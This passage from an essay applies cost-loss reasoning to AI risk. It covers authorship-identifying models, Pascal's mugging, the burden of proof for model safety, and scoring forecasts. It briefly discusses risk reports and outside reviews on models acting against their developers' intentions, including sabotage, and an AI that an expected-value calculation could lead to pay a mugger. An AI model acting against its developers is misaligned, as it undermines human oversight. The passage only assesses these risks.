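| Post the review as written | 0 | 6% × 50 = 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite it, then post | 1 | 3% × 50 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
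| Don't post | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Rewriting is still the best choice, by a small margin. Silence is the worst, even though it is the only option with no risk to the writer. Piper defends anonymity in The Argument because she wants to hear important things that people could lose their jobs for saying. A rule that counted only the writer's risk would leave out that benefit to readers.

### Testing before acting

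Sometimes it is better to make a small effort to find out whether a claim is true. In Arbital's example, someone buying a house in San Francisco might pay a third party to check that the seller owns it. The seller almost certainly does, but with millions of dollars at stake, even a small doubt is worth removing.

Suppose again that a fully effective precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, and the danger has a probability of 10%. Without more information, the precaution is worth taking. Now suppose a test would detect the danger 90% of the time if it were real, and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 1.1%, below the 2% needed to justify the precaution. Taking the precaution only when the test detects the danger has an expected cost of 0.59, made up of 0.09 for precautions and 0.50 for dangers the test misses. Always taking the precaution costs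 1, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.41.

If the test detected only half of real dangers, a clean result would lower the probability of danger only to 5.3%. The precaution would still be worth taking, so the test couldn't change the decision and wouldn't justify even a small fee.

The person writing the review could test this by giving several models other unpublished passages they have written, without sharing the review itself. If a model names them, they should rewrite the review. If none does, that is good evidence about today's models but much weaker evidence about those an employer could use next year. Cheap tests are more decisive for questions about current systems, such as whether Piper's photo prompt helped, which Goedecke largely answered for $15.

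### Accusing the wrong author

The employer has to decide whether to accuse someone. Suppose a model names one former employee as the author, and a wrong accusation would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, an accusation is justified only if *p* × 1 is more than (1 − *p*) × 9, which means *p* must be above 90%. A 50% chance that the model is right is therefore too low to justify an accusation, even though it gave the employee good reason to be careful.

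The model's mistakes may also be unusually believable, since it can confuse people from the same social circle, as it did with Piper's friends. Colleagues who have read each other's emails for years may write alike, so if the model names the wrong person, it could easily be someone the employer already suspected.

False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this for weather forecasts and found that a forecaster may do better by setting the probability threshold for a warning above the cost-loss ratio. A company that sends its staff an urgent memo about every rumoured AI ability should probably raise its threshold too, though an individual who takes precautions privately doesn't have this problem.

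### Pascal's mugging

The cost-loss rule can be exploited if there is no limit on the size of the loss, because anyone can make up a bigger one. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and the stranger's number is far larger still.

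The threat is almost certainly a lie, but a short computer program can define the number of victims. Under a prior based on simplicity, such as Solomonoff's, the threat's probability therefore shrinks much more slowly than the number of victims grows, so the expected loss from refusing is enormous. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he worried that an AI built to follow this calculation would, and he had no satisfactory solution.

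*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is nearly 100 days, and he hands over the wallet.

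Someone could do the same with AI by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance that the next model will work out from a photo of a puddle how to destroy all life forever. If that loss is unlimited, any precaution is justified. Someone else could claim an equally small chance that delaying the model would prevent an unlimited paradise. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought such possibilities cancel out, since paying the mugger might just as well cause the deaths. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with numbers this large even a tiny imbalance decides the matter.

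One remedy is to limit how much any loss can count. If the limit is a billion times the cost of the precaution, we can ignore any probability below one in a billion. Bostrom's Pascal can't do this because he has said his utility is unbounded. But once a disaster reaches the limit, additional deaths count for nothing, and any particular limit is hard to justify.

Another remedy is to discount such claims more heavily. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of being able to decide the fate of *N* people should fall in proportion to 1/*N*, since few people can ever be in that position. A mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that if *N* is large enough, no evidence could overcome the discount. Even if the mugger tore a burning hole in the sky, you would still have to call the offer a lie. Evidence could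 overcome the discount for losses on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ for such a case, which would take 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He found the result unsatisfying but knew of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and this kind of influence.

A simpler version is to discount any claim that nobody can test. This stops most muggers, but it could reward a company for making its systems hard to test, and some real dangers can't be tested safely in advance.

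A mechanism, meaning an account of how the loss would come about, is better treated as evidence for a claim than as a condition for considering it. Requiring one would rule out "magic powers" and allow "the model has read your blog", but it would not screen out every argument that depends on a minute probability. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. He has a mechanism, and his argument still depends on that tiny chance. The requirement could also exclude real abilities that have not yet been explained, as with models that predict sex from the retina.

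In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This seems especially important when the probabilities are invented. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, so a decision that depends on the difference has no sound basis. For claims about AI, limiting losses and requiring some evidence for the probability will stop most muggings, even if the philosophical problem remains unsolved.

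High stakes alone don't make an argument a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky regretted coining the term because people began to use it for any charity with a grand aim, however likely it was to succeed. He also thought the numbers in Bostrom's version were too small to cause the problem, since he would put the probability that the mugger had the claimed powers below one in 10¹⁸. A 6% chance of losing a reference is an ordinary risk, and so is a 1% chance of a catastrophe if decent evidence supports the 1%.

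### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is too weak to settle a question. Doubt about a model's safety delays its release if the company must show that the model is safe, but not if critics must show that it is dangerous. Each side can phrase its view as the default and demand proof from the other, so we can't decide where the burden belongs from how a claim is worded.

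Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

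These judgments are consistent, because "unlikely" is different from "ruled out". Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is really 10%. The best guess is 0.5%, yet the overall probability is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

With a threshold of 2%, the precaution is worth taking even though the reviewer thinks the risk is probably well below that. Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities also stops being valid as the models improve.

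The case for placing the burden on the developer is strong. It controls the models and holds most of the evidence, so it can usually investigate more easily than anyone else. It also profits from a release while other people bear much of the risk. If critics had the burden, a company could protect itself by not looking for problems. Outsiders can't easily do the investigation themselves, because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed to avoid helping competitors.

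One argument against requiring proof of safety before release is that no number of tests can prove that a model will never do something. Even showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tries takes about three million tries without a failure. A developer that had to rule out every danger could never release anything, and the public would lose the benefits. A cautious company that waits may also be overtaken by a careless one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over this. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility and argued that the company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. He may be right, but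 any leading company could make the same argument, so it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular model is safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because they are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views.

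Developers should probably be responsible for producing the evidence, and the stakes should determine how strong it must be. "Probably fine" is good enough for a tool that guesses where photos were taken, but not for a system that might cause a catastrophe. Easy precautions can also start earlier than burdensome ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to come before the danger, so a plausible crossing is a good reason to take at least the easy precautions.

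### Recording a forecast

Words such as "low" are hard to score. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's rating for misalignment later rose from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can't tell from these words whether the probability doubled or grew a hundredfold.

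Piper's forecast about anonymous reviews is more specific. She expects that "within a year or two" companies will be able to paste a detailed review from the job site Glassdoor into an AI and learn who wrote it. To make this scoreable, someone could write:

"There is a 40% probability that, by May 1, 2028, a published test will show that a publicly available model can name who wrote at least half of 200 or more anonymous employer reviews without web search. Each reviewer must have at least 50 public posts under their own name. If nobody publishes a test of this kind by then, the forecast is void."

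The forecaster should also keep the original number and record the date, the main reasons, and every later change. Giving probabilities for several dates, such as 20% by 2027 and 65% by 2030, helps distinguish a forecast that was a year early from one that was simply wrong.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is twice the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 40% scores 0.72 if the event happens and 0.32 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If someone really believes the probability is *q* but writes down *p*, they should expect a score of

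2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first part depends on what they write, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so reporting their actual belief gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 40% and writes 40% has an expected score of 0.48. If they write 0% to sound tough-minded, their expected score worsens to 0.80.

The Brier score works less well for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 1.96 and a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores 2.00, although the second was far more wrong. The logarithmic score, −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly, at 6.6 and 19.9 bits.

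We can learn little about a forecaster from a single result under either score, since events with a 40% chance often happen and often don't. With 50 forecasts of about 40%, we can check whether roughly 20 came true. Nobody can collect 50 outcomes for a global catastrophe, so forecasts of one are more useful if they include earlier, checkable signs, such as whether outside reviewers will conclude by a certain date that a model has crossed a stated warning threshold.
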